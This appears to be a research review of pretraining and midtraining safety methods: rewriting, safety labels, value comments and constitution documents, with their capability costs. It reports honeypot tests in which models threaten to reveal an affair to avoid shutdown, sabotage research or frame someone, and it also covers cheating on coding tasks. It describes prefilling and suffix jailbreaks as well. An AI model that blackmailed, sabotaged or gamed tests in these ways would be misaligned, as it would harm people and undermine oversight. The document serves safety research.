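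### Whether rewriting restores lost facts

A filter that removes every page about war, crime or disease also removes facts. Rewriting might help capability simply by putting those facts back.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same recipe and model size with a budget of 600 billion tokens. They started each run on safe pages only and added the rewritten pages and other safety material after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the tokens, or never. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks and also lists TriviaQA separately.

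| Start of safety material | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| After 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| After 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

Starting immediately averaged 1.1 points higher than never starting, and nearly all of the difference came from TriviaQA. TriviaQA tests factual recall, so this looks like good evidence that the rewritten pages restore knowledge.

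The earlier results from Maini and colleagues contradict this. When they removed the harmful pages, the TriviaQA score fell by only 0.6 points, and adding the rewritten pages lowered it by another 1.6. Their full mixture scored 1.3 points lower than safe pages alone, but in the later study's corresponding comparison, the full mixture scored 6.7 points higher.

The reason may lie in how the teams posed the questions. The same kind of model scored about 33 percent in one study and at most 13 in the other, so the two teams probably posed them differently. Without worked examples, a base model's score depends partly on whether it answers briefly in the expected form. Many rewritten pages are conversations, and the refusal dialogues are exchanges between a user and an assistant, so a model trained on billions of tokens of such text could be better at answering questions without knowing more. Another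 explanation, from Sam and colleagues, is that models learn efficiently from clean synthetic text whatever its subject.

Rewriting can also remove facts. *Safety Pretraining* includes an example based on a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the part of the rewrite that the paper prints, a parent explains to a child that racism once led people to do terrible things, but neither the town nor the year appears. A model trained on the rewrite would learn something about the moral significance of lynching but less about what happened in Duluth.

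The clearest case of knowledge lost through filtering is an artificial one. Li, Tang and colleagues invented drugs and health effects, some of them harmful, and trained models of 135 million parameters on sentences about them. Removing every sentence that mentioned a harmful effect lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. But the harmless questions included ones about side effects, so part of the drop follows directly from the design. Filtering web text loses less knowledge because most facts appear on many pages, and training on safe pages alone lowered the scores of Maini and colleagues' model by only 0.1 points on average.

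The restored-facts explanation is therefore unproven. Sam and colleagues did not train a model on the raw corpus, so their results cannot show whether rewriting pages lowers capability compared with leaving them alone. Only Maini and colleagues made that comparison, and they found no detectable difference. GSM8K accuracy fell from 7.7 to 4.7 percent in their full mixture, but this is unlikely to be a lasting effect of the refusals and moral lessons, since the equivalent model in the later study scored 7.4 percent.

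### Keeping toxic text in the corpus

Training on safe pages alone made models easier to attack, which suggests that some harmful text is useful for safety. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts in the total ranged from 0 to 25 percent. They trained each model twice with different random seeds.

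The hypothesis was that a model trained on more toxic text would represent toxicity more distinctly. A network has fewer internal dimensions than concepts to represent, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones, and suppressing one concept disturbs the others. In a toy model, a pattern became less entangled with other patterns as its share of the training data grew. In the larger models, simple classifiers reading the internal activations detected toxicity slightly better when forum posts made up 25 percent of the models' training data.

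The researchers then steered the models by shifting their activations away from the toxic direction during text generation. The table shows the toxicity of the output on prompts about minority groups, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text.

| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean only | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
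| Clean only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% forum posts | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% forum posts | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% forum posts | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the forum posts made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the model trained on the posts was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering and had a much lower loss. The posts also made other corrections more effective. After DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity was 27.5 with the posts and 38.9 without them. The posts helped less with ordinary fine-tuning, where toxicity was 37.6 with them and 39.3 without. Of the shares tested, steering worked best when the posts made up 10 percent of the training data, and the benefit shrank above that.

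Unusually, this experiment also measures the loss increase from interference in nats. All the models trained on the same amount of clean text, so displacement did not cause the increase from 2.60 to 2.62 before steering. For comparison, displacing 10 percent of a 20-billion-token run with useless text would raise the loss by about 0.016 nats under the 2022 constants. At this high dose, abusive forum posts seem to do about as much damage by interference as by displacement, though the losses are rounded to hundredths and the difference is small.

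Neither effect showed up much in benchmark scores. In a further comparison, Li, Chen and colleagues held the total number of tokens constant, so the forum posts replaced clean text. MMLU rose from a score of 31.2 percent with no posts to 32.8 percent with 20 percent posts, then fell to 31.4 percent with 25 percent posts.

The result concerns insulting language in small models and may not carry over to deception or help with weapons. But it weakens the case for deleting harmful pages before training. A developer who keeps them preserves whatever else a model can learn from them, and can add annotations explaining what is wrong with them.

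### Comments in the voice of the assistant

Minder and colleagues inserted the short first-person comments described earlier into about a tenth of their documents. Half of the annotated text, measured in tokens, came from pages that SafeLM's classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and the other half came from a random sample of harmless pages. If comments had appeared only on harmful pages, the model might have learned to express its values only when something was wrong.

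The researchers inserted the comments so that the model processes the rest of the page as it would without them. When predicting the words after a comment, the model cannot use the comment, and the position numbers of those words continue from the last word before it.

They compared five models of 3 billion parameters, each with a budget of 500 billion tokens:

- The plain model trained on the original pages.
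- The filtered model learned nothing from the harmful pages.
- The early model trained on pages with comments from the first step.
- The late model trained on the same comments only in midtraining, at the end of pretraining.
- The repeated model trained on the comments at both times.

The early and late models trained on the same tokens, so the amount of moral content cannot explain any difference between them. All five models then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations. The language model that wrote the comments also wrote the assistant's answers in these conversations, following the same constitution.

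#### Effects on behavior

The team measured three kinds of behavior. The first test had 678 questions, each with four possible actions, only one of which complied with the constitution. The second used moral dilemmas unrelated to the training documents. In one, an AI system finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and hiding them so that patients keep access to the drug. The third measured resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

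All three models with comments resisted jailbreaks better than the plain and filtered models. Only the early and repeated models improved substantially on the constitution questions and the dilemmas. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest.

A smaller set of runs, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, gives some indication of how the effect changes with scale.

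| Test | Early model's lead over late, smaller runs | Early model's lead over late, larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in dilemmas | About 4 points | 19 points |
| Harder constitution questions | About 7 points | 14 points |
| All constitution questions | Similar at both scales | Similar at both scales |
| Jailbreaks | None (late equal or slightly better) | None (late equal or slightly better) |

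The early model's advantage over the plain model on the dilemmas grew from about 2 points to 18. The late comments had essentially no benefit on this test at either scale.

The larger effect at the larger scale is encouraging for using the method in large models, but the comparison covers only two scales, with one training run of each kind. The larger runs had more parameters, more text and about five times as many comments, so it is unclear which of these increased the effect. The researchers scored the probabilities the models gave to written options, because models this small often hedged or refused when writing freely.

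The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. It largely disappeared when Minder and colleagues post-trained on the original answers from public datasets instead of answers written in the voice of the comments. Changing the share of safety prompts in post-training from 0 to 60 percent had much less effect.

To test whether the comments only made the models familiar with the style of the post-training answers, the team removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The plain model then never cited that article. The early model still cited such articles at 21 percent of its usual rate on average, so it was drawing on something learned in pretraining. In the smaller runs, third-person comments and neutral summaries of the page left scores on the constitution questions close to the plain model's, so the benefit came from the content and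 voice of the comments, not simply from additional text.

Further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material weakened the effects. All the models did worse on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, though the early and repeated models still did better than the others. Compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry material prevented most of the damage in every model, with or without comments.

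#### Effects on capability

Each annotated page had its own training window, with 128 positions reserved for the comment. The plain model used the same windows without the comments. The comments therefore seem to have displaced no ordinary text, so the comparison measures only interference. In a run with full windows, the comments would also displace 0.55 percent of the tokens, with the tiny effect on loss estimated above.

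Minder and colleagues report that capability was generally preserved, except for the small drop mentioned earlier, which appeared only in the late and repeated models at the larger scale. They think the drop may be due to chance or limited capacity.

The capacity explanation fits the pattern poorly. The early model learned the same comments and showed more sign of having absorbed their values, so it should have lost capability as well. The late and repeated models shared a longer last stage of training, which took about 73,000 steps instead of the usual 25,000 because the annotated pages came back a second time with only the comments counting toward the loss. Roughly two thirds of the sequences in that stage therefore trained the models only on the comments, just as the learning rate was falling to zero. This could have weakened ordinary skills slightly. But the smaller runs used the same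 design without a drop, so chance remains a good explanation.

#### The expense of writing the comments

Writing the comments took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice the 6,300 needed for the larger pretraining run. As with Tice and colleagues' documents, the computation needed to write them does not depend on the size of the model that trains on the text. At the same efficiency, a model with 300 billion parameters would need a hundred times as much computation to train on the same text, so the comments would add about 2 percent. Repeating the final stage with poorly packed pages took another 1,900 GPU-hours, most of which better software would avoid.

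### Safety labels after every passage

Li, Tang and colleagues annotated text with labels, which can be much shorter than comments. They used a small classifier to label each passage of up to 100 words as either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence, and inserted the label directly after the passage. An unsafe label also ends the document. They treated the answers in post-training the same way. The finished model therefore labels its own writing every few sentences and stops if it labels the last passage unsafe.

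The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The model trained on labeled text did about as well as the standard one on ordinary tasks.

| Test | Standard | Labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six knowledge and common-sense tests | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Preferred to a reference answer on everyday instructions | 23.3% | 22.3% |
| Helpful on everyday instructions | 93.7% | 96.0% |
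| IFEval, strict scoring | 27.4% | 28.1% |

The 0.8-point drop on the knowledge tests could be due to chance. The two middle rows use 300 instructions, so a one-point difference is only three answers.

Displacement would explain very little of the drop. If 100 words take 130 tokens and a label takes five, the labels make up nearly 4 percent of the text, a far larger share than the comments in Minder and colleagues' experiment. The labels also carry less information, because most of them are "Safe." Even so, the rough conversion from tokens to test scores gives a loss of a few hundredths of a point.

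The right baseline for judging the benefit is adding labels only in post-training, which leaves pretraining unchanged. The researchers tested all four combinations, with and without labels at each stage. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In the suffix attack, an algorithm searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply.

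| Labels in | Unsafe answers, prefilling attack | Unsafe answers, suffix attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Like the comments, the pretraining labels helped only when post-training built on them. With labels in pretraining alone, the suffix attack succeeded more often than with no labels. Most of the improvement came from post-training, and using labels in both stages cut the remaining unsafe answers by more than half.

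In the experiments with invented drugs, labels also did better than rewriting. Li, Tang and colleagues trained one model on rewritten versions of the sentences that explained how to cause a harmful effect. The prefilling attack still elicited the harmful answer 43 percent of the time, because the model could work backwards from harmless sentences about what each drug does. Removing those sentences and adding labels gave a rate of 7.6 percent, with 75.0 percent accuracy on harmless questions.

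Fewer labels would use fewer tokens, but they gave less protection. In models with 360 million parameters, prefilling produced unsafe answers 21 percent of the time with a label every 100 words and 39 percent of the time with one every 300 words.

Labels offer little protection against someone who controls the model completely. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the labeled model gave unsafe answers to 79.5 percent of harmful requests. The figure was 7 percent when the provider mixed in some safety data and prompted the model to begin with a label.

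### Early and late insertion

Several of these experiments bear on whether moral content works better early or late in pretraining. The answer affects the cost, because a developer must commit to early material before an expensive run begins.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) tests whether it matters when a model sees the markers for good and bad text. Under repeated attack with prompts designed to draw out bad behavior, models trained with markers throughout always behaved better than models that had them only for the last 330 million tokens, and usually better than models that had them for the last 1.6 billion. Maini and colleagues found a similar gap with their warning markers. After math fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 8 percent of the time with markers in pretraining and about 30 percent of the time with markers only in fine-tuning.

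In these comparisons, the models given annotated text early also received more of it. A large amount spread over training worked better than a small amount at the end, but it is unclear how much of the benefit came from timing. Minder and colleagues controlled for the amount, so their result is the best evidence that early insertion is better in itself. That result applies to values but not to jailbreaks, for which late comments were enough.

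Sam and colleagues found that the best time to start adding safety material depended on the decoding method and on whether the model was later fine-tuned. With ordinary decoding, base models were safest when the safety material began 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining. After math fine-tuning, starting at about 20 percent worked best. With filtered decoding, starting at the beginning of pretraining was best in most tests, probably because the model had more training in associating the warning marker with harmful text. Later starts meant less safety material in total, but more material did not consistently give better results. The researchers averaged over repeated samples of each model's answers but not over repeated training runs, so some differences between start times may be due to chance variation between runs.

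Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding documents only in a short stage at the end of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. Their documents closely resembled the test questions, so even late training could teach the tested behavior directly. The comments in Minder and colleagues' study did not closely resemble the test dilemmas, so the model had to apply its values to a new kind of situation to choose well. Early insertion may matter more for this broader generalization than for a specific behavior, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

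None of the experiments suggests that introducing rewritten or annotated text earlier in pretraining reduces capability more than introducing it later. Sam and colleagues' average capability score was highest with the earliest start, and in Minder and colleagues' larger runs, only the models with late comments lost capability.

A practical disadvantage of early insertion is that if a developer revises its constitution after pretraining, the comments in the corpus still express the old one. Replacing them means writing new comments and repeating the run. Larger models may also need less early material for some purposes. In Li, Tang and colleagues' experiments with models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, larger models learned to recognize unsafe text much better than small ones when labels appeared only in post-training, although labeling in both stages still worked better. They suggest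 labeling only a later part of the corpus for large models, which would reduce the expense, but they have not tested whether the protection would last.

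## Small doses of value-laden text late in training

Developers use much less value-laden text when they add it after most of pretraining is done. Recent experiments used between 5 million and 1 billion tokens, compared with the 5.5 billion that Tice and colleagues spread through a whole training run. Such small amounts displace almost no other text, so any loss of capability depends mainly on whether the value-laden text itself damages the model. The benefit is harder to establish, because later training can weaken it.

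### Doses and replay

Five studies from 2026 show the range of doses. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude models on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues taught open models a written specification of good conduct before fine-tuning them to follow it. OpenAI reused documents from Tice and colleagues. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* used invented rules for assigning sea-trading runs to crews, which no model could have learned from the web. *Alignment midtraining for animals* used documents that encourage compassion for animals.

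The table compares these doses with an illustrative pretraining budget of 15 trillion tokens, about what the largest K2-Horizon model used.

| Study | Value-laden tokens | Tokens per million of a 15-trillion-token budget |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | 5.12 million | 0.3 |
| Kutasov and colleagues, first set of stories | 14 million | 0.9 |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | 41 million | 2.7 |
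| OpenAI | 340 million | 23 |
| Kutasov and colleagues, largest set of documents | 350 million | 23 |
| Tice and colleagues, extra stage | 500 million | 33 |
| *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, largest dose | 1 billion | 67 |

Adding an equal amount of replay data doubles each of these figures. The stress tests mixed their documents one to one with Dolmino, an open collection of midtraining text. They also made four passes over the documents, all counted in the dose. The largest dose therefore required 250 million tokens of new writing but 2 billion tokens of training.

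Even 2 billion tokens are only 0.013 percent of a 15-trillion-token run. Under the 2022 constants, displacing that many would raise the loss by about 0.000003 nats, 1/75 of the increase from displacing 1 percent.

Replay also limits how often a model brings up the new material. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, notes from the AI testing group Apollo Research, describes a common recipe that adds an equal amount of web text so that the model does not mention the documents' contents in unrelated conversations. Apollo omitted the web text from some experiments so that the model would use the new information during tests. OpenAI also trained on the documents alone, which saves tokens but risks more forgetting.

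A developer can avoid the extra tokens by spreading the documents through an already planned midtraining stage, since the rest of the text in that stage serves as replay. The K2 Team's midtraining used about 1.9 trillion tokens, so a billion tokens of documents would make up about 0.05 percent of the stage. However, in Tice and colleagues' models, the effect of documents spread this way lasted less well through post-training, so the option that uses the fewest tokens may also have a weaker effect.

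### Stories and documents about a constitution

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop models from misbehaving in honeypots, which are test scenarios that tempt them to do so. Anthropic had found this failure in its own models and other companies' models. In one honeypot, a model handling a company's email reads that it will soon be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Two related honeypots give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

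The team's explanation was that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation with tools to use and a conflict to resolve, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI system in a research-sabotage scenario had a name other than Claude.

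If the explanation is right, training on better stories should reduce misbehavior. The researchers had a language model write 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that act in line with the constitution. They trained a base model on the stories and then fine-tuned it on general conversations. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less in the honeypots than a model that had only the fine-tuning, although the stories were not about blackmail or the other test situations.

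Larger and more varied collections worked better. The researchers wrote more than 300 million tokens of documents about the constitution, including blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and some fiction. These lowered the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent. A mixture with more emphasis on stories lowered it from 65 to 19 percent. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount they tried.

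Kutasov and colleagues also tested stories about emotional steadiness, in which an AI character sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents cut misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They do not know whether the emotional content mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

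The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behavior. Anthropic has used these methods in its production models since Claude Opus 4.5.

### Advice to users

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on conversations. These are post-training data, so they don't use any of the pretraining budget, but they show how much effect a small amount of well-chosen text can have. The table gives the average misalignment rate on the three honeypots.

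| Conversations used for fine-tuning | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the assistant avoids the bad action | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that discuss the ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

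Training on the advice matched the results of training on the larger set of test-like scenarios, with 28 times fewer tokens. The advice data also resembles the tests much less, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses act with less human approval. On a broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice had the best overall misbehavior score, ahead of both models trained on test-like scenarios.

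The quality of the answers accounted for most of the difference. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent.

These results make it hard to put a single figure on the benefit per token. Three million tokens of good advice had a larger effect than 30 million tokens of correct but unexplained behavior. A developer worried about displacement could therefore improve the text before cutting the number of documents.

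### A possible saving in fine-tuning

Value-laden documents might also reduce the data needed elsewhere in training. Li, Wichers and colleagues observe that examples of good behavior can fit several different motives. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie. One copy had already trained on documents that attributed such preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy favored cheaper options in art and transportation, while the second favored pro-American positions in politics.

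For a more serious test, they wrote a specification that explains why an AI system should not fear being replaced and why good ends do not justify harmful means. They turned it into 41 million tokens of documents and trained two open models with 32 billion parameters on them. They then fine-tuned both models on single-turn conversations that followed the specification and included written reasoning. They tested each model by putting it in charge of a company's email and letting it discover that it might be replaced.

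| Training | Misalignment rate, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment rate, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor specification-based fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents alone fell far short of the combined result, but they reduced the amount of fine-tuning needed for a given result. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did.

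Whether this saves tokens overall depends on how long the conversations are. Suppose 2,000 conversations after midtraining work as well as 80,000 without it, and each conversation has 500 tokens. The developer avoids 39 million tokens of fine-tuning but adds 41 million tokens of documents, so the total hardly changes. Midtraining could still be worthwhile, because good fine-tuning examples are expensive to write and check, and developers want to keep the last steps of training for capabilities.

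The saving may also disappear with enough fine-tuning data. At the largest amount tested, Qwen3's misalignment rate was near zero with or without the documents. A developer who planned to collect that much data anyway would gain nothing from the documents on this test, though a harder test might still show a difference.

The stress-test researchers independently tested the models that Li, Wichers and colleagues had released and measured misalignment rates of 3 percent for Qwen2.5 and 11 percent for Qwen3, close to the published 5 and 7 percent. They then replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with answers that contradicted the specification. When they replaced 2 percent of the answers, Qwen2.5's rate was 31 percent with the documents and 65 percent without them. When they replaced 20 percent, the documents no longer kept the rate below that of the original model.

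The cheese result was less consistent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with six models and two sets of values, only about half of the twelve comparisons showed that the documents changed what a model learned from the cheese conversations.

### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

OpenAI started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model it released in 2025. It trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good-conduct documents, another on the same amount of their bad-conduct documents, and the third on neither. It then gave all three fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. OpenAI left out safety training because it might have hidden the documents' effect.

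As expected, the good-conduct model did best on the multiple-choice questions from the original study and the bad-conduct model did worst, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found.

On seven conversational tests that were more realistic, the two kinds of documents mostly had the same effect. The tests included deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, compliance with OpenAI's rules, and a version of the blackmail scenario. The models trained on documents did at least as well as the third model on every test, even when the documents described AI systems behaving badly. Good-conduct documents had a clear advantage only on blackmail, and the bad-conduct model did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being.

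OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment more prominent to the model, which may have helped it pick up good behavior during reinforcement learning. If so, part of the benefit comes from the documents discussing AI conduct at all, and their moral content matters less than intended.

In the last set of tests, the models had tools and longer tasks, some of which let them break rules secretly and some of which were coding problems they could pass only by cheating. On average across these tests, the three models did not differ significantly. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that it tried only one kind of document.

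### Conflicting examples

The stress tests examined what happens when later training is ambiguous or slightly wrong. The models had to assign trading runs to crews. One set of documents described AI dispatchers that follow a charter that prioritizes crews with less recent work, and another described dispatchers that choose the cheapest crew. The control models got the same number of tokens of ordinary text.

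All the models then trained on 8,192 example assignments for which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the examples taught the task without revealing which motive was right. The tests afterwards used cases where the two motives conflicted. In a second version, 164 of the examples (2 percent) showed the assistant choosing the cheapest crew against the charter. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter.

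| Tokens of charter documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% of examples favor the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 5% |
| 20 million | 84% | 15% |
| 190 million | 90% | 13% |
| 1 billion | 89% | 17% |

The 20-million-token model came from an earlier version of the recipe, whose control scored 53 percent with ambiguous examples, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable. But adding text beyond 190 million tokens clearly brought little improvement, and no dose protected the model against a few conflicting examples. In a smaller, 12-billion-parameter model, charter-following was still improving at 50 million tokens, the largest dose it received.

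Conflicting examples can also push a model toward the charter. When the researchers gave the GLM control model 164 examples that favored the charter, its rate rose from 37 to 77 percent. The same number of examples raised the rate of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 control to 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for 190 million tokens of documents with ambiguous examples. The 164 examples are 300 to 1,200 tokens each, so they total at most about 200,000 tokens. When a developer can demonstrate the right behavior, demonstrations are far more effective per token than documents.

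The main argument for documents is that they might teach behavior nobody can demonstrate. To test this, the researchers wrote documents that mentioned all seven of the charter's rules for choosing a crew, but used only five of the rules in the example assignments. This time every example followed the charter. On cases that depended on the other two rules, the documents raised GLM's rate from 19 to 53 percent and Gemma's from 26 to 37 percent. These rates are still too low for a developer to rely on.

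Much of the effect came from worked examples in the documents. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the usual documents raised charter-following from 22 to 65 percent. Documents that only described the charter, with the same number of tokens, raised it to 37 percent. Nearly all the comparisons use a single training run, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### Compassion for animals

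*Alignment midtraining for animals* measured how well a value survives unrelated training. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 2,500 documents and another on a similar number of questions and answers about animal welfare. They then tested both models on a benchmark of 26 requests for advice on situations that affect animals, such as moving a colony of foxes out of a park. A language model judged whether each answer considered the animals' interests. After this first test, they trained both models on ordinary conversations unrelated to animals.

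| Unrelated conversations | Score after training on documents | Score after training on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large advantage disappeared after 5,000 conversations. The model trained on questions and answers reached almost the same final score as the model trained on documents, even though the documents contained 27 times as many tokens as the answers (5.12 million against 0.19 million).

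But both models in this comparison had learned about animal welfare. In another experiment, the control model trained on documents about urban density instead. After 5,000 unrelated conversations, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7 percent and the control 44.8 percent. So some of the documents' effect lasted, even though they had no lasting advantage over question-and-answer pairs. The model trained on animal documents also showed more compassion toward people, whom the documents never mentioned.

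The score also varied with the language model that wrote the documents. Given the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced documents that gave a score of 46.7 percent, compared with 38.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3 percent for Grok-4-Fast. Each figure comes from one training run.

### Effects on capability

Kutasov and colleagues report no capability tests, and neither does Anthropic's blog post on model spec midtraining. The largest reductions in misalignment are therefore reported without any measurement of whether the value-laden text interfered with capabilities.

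OpenAI did test capability, and its three models did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, or on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. This is good evidence against serious damage, especially since OpenAI used no replay. Extensive reasoning training after the value-laden text may have partly repaired any earlier loss, but a developer cares mainly about the finished model. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a difference of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

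The stress-test researchers tested GLM-4.5-Air after training on 190 million tokens of documents. MMLU scores stayed about the same, while scores on IFEval, which tests precise instruction-following, fell slightly. The models also refused somewhat more harmless requests. Their ability to predict ordinary web text changed only a little, which is useful evidence that the documents did little general damage, because this measure is closer than a benchmark score to the loss in the scaling formulas.

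*Alignment midtraining for animals* used one capability test, HellaSwag. The model trained on the documents scored 79 percent and the original model scored 77 percent, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. These results are compatible with a loss of up to about 4 points, so they don't show that the documents left capability unchanged.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its good traits, then on conversations that showed them. The final models' scores were mostly unchanged for chat quality and for SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software. But the team had spent many weeks on midtraining without good results and often saw severe capability losses along the way. A small addition displaces too little other text to explain severe losses, so they were caused by interference.

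The team thinks it helped to start midtraining from a pretrained model instead of one that had already learned to hold conversations, because the documents could erase basic chat skills. In the later fine-tuning, mixing the new conversations with ordinary ones helped a lot. Without them, the model sometimes became worse at using tools, because the new conversations contained no examples of tool use. In an early attempt to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, the model learned to ask for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

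A loss of skill can also look like an improvement in behavior. For example, a model that has forgotten how to send email cannot email a blackmail threat. Researchers therefore need capability tests to interpret their behavioral results, even if they are not interested in the safety tax.

Apollo's results support the advice about order. It trained models on about 20 million tokens of documents after post-training, which it calls "definitely not ideal," and saw scores fall on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One model, gpt-oss-120b, ended 2 to 10 percent of its responses in gibberish, while another, Kimi K2.5, almost never did. OpenAI used about 17 times as many tokens before post-training and found no significant loss. The models and methods differ, but the comparison suggests that when the documents are used in training matters more than how much text they contain.

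### Why the findings differ

The results differ partly because the models were trained differently after the documents. The best results come from studies in which later training encouraged the same behavior as the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned on conversations that followed the same specification, and Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless conduct. OpenAI trained on reasoning tasks with no safety component, and the effect mostly faded. In the stress tests, a few examples of contrary behavior overrode it. Minder and colleagues had similarly found that the benefit of comments inserted into web pages depended on answers in the same voice during post-training.

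The method of later training may matter as well as its content. One stress test replaced the example assignments with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. The documents then raised charter-following by only 8 points when the model did not reason in writing before choosing. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the cheapest crew.

The documents also differed in scope. Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI system making a choice in a particular situation, while those about Claude's constitution cover a whole character and the reasons behind it. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that adding reasons to a list of five rules improved behavior in new situations, but so did adding more detailed rules. The stress tests suggest that examples matter more than description. These results are compatible if good documents need both examples and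 description, which Kutasov and colleagues also recommend for training as a whole.

The choice of tests explains some of the remaining gap. Both Anthropic studies rely heavily on scenarios in which a model can harm people to avoid being replaced. OpenAI also found that good-conduct documents helped with blackmail, so the studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. They differ on how far the improvement extends. Kutasov and colleagues also saw gains on a broader automated assessment, while OpenAI saw no average gain in tasks with tools. No study has yet put the same documents through both companies' later training and tests, which would show which of these differences matters most.

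### When the benefit is disputed

A cost near zero does not make the documents worthwhile if they have no effect. It does mean that a developer needs little confidence in them. If the documents have a probability p of working, a benefit b if they do, and a cost c, they are worth including when

p × b > c

If c included only displaced tokens, a developer who thought the documents had a 5 percent chance of preventing serious misconduct would include them. Writing them is also cheap. At the $500 per billion tokens that Tice and colleagues paid, the 250 million tokens used for the largest dose in the stress tests would cost $125, before any rewriting.

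The larger burden is staff time, which does not depend on the number of tokens. Google DeepMind's team spent weeks of staff time getting midtraining to work, and a developer has to check each attempt for lost skills. Staff could instead improve the post-training data. In Anthropic's honeypots, post-training on 3 million tokens of advice nearly eliminated misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the two approaches added up, but a developer with limited staff should compare midtraining on documents with the best other use of that time. The evidence favors demonstrations for behavior that the developer can demonstrate.

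Documents could also make a model look safer than it is. In the stress tests, one model followed the charter 90 percent of the time and another only 13 percent, yet they gave nearly the same answers when asked about it. Their answers described the rules correctly and favored following rules over making a profit. A developer who only interviewed the models would have concluded that the documents had worked in both cases. Avoiding this mistake requires tests in which the model has to act.

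Late insertion makes such tests easier to run. Two copies of the same pretrained model can be trained, one with the documents and one with an equal amount of ordinary text, and both put through the developer's usual post-training. Comparing the two models measures the documents' effect on behavior and capability.

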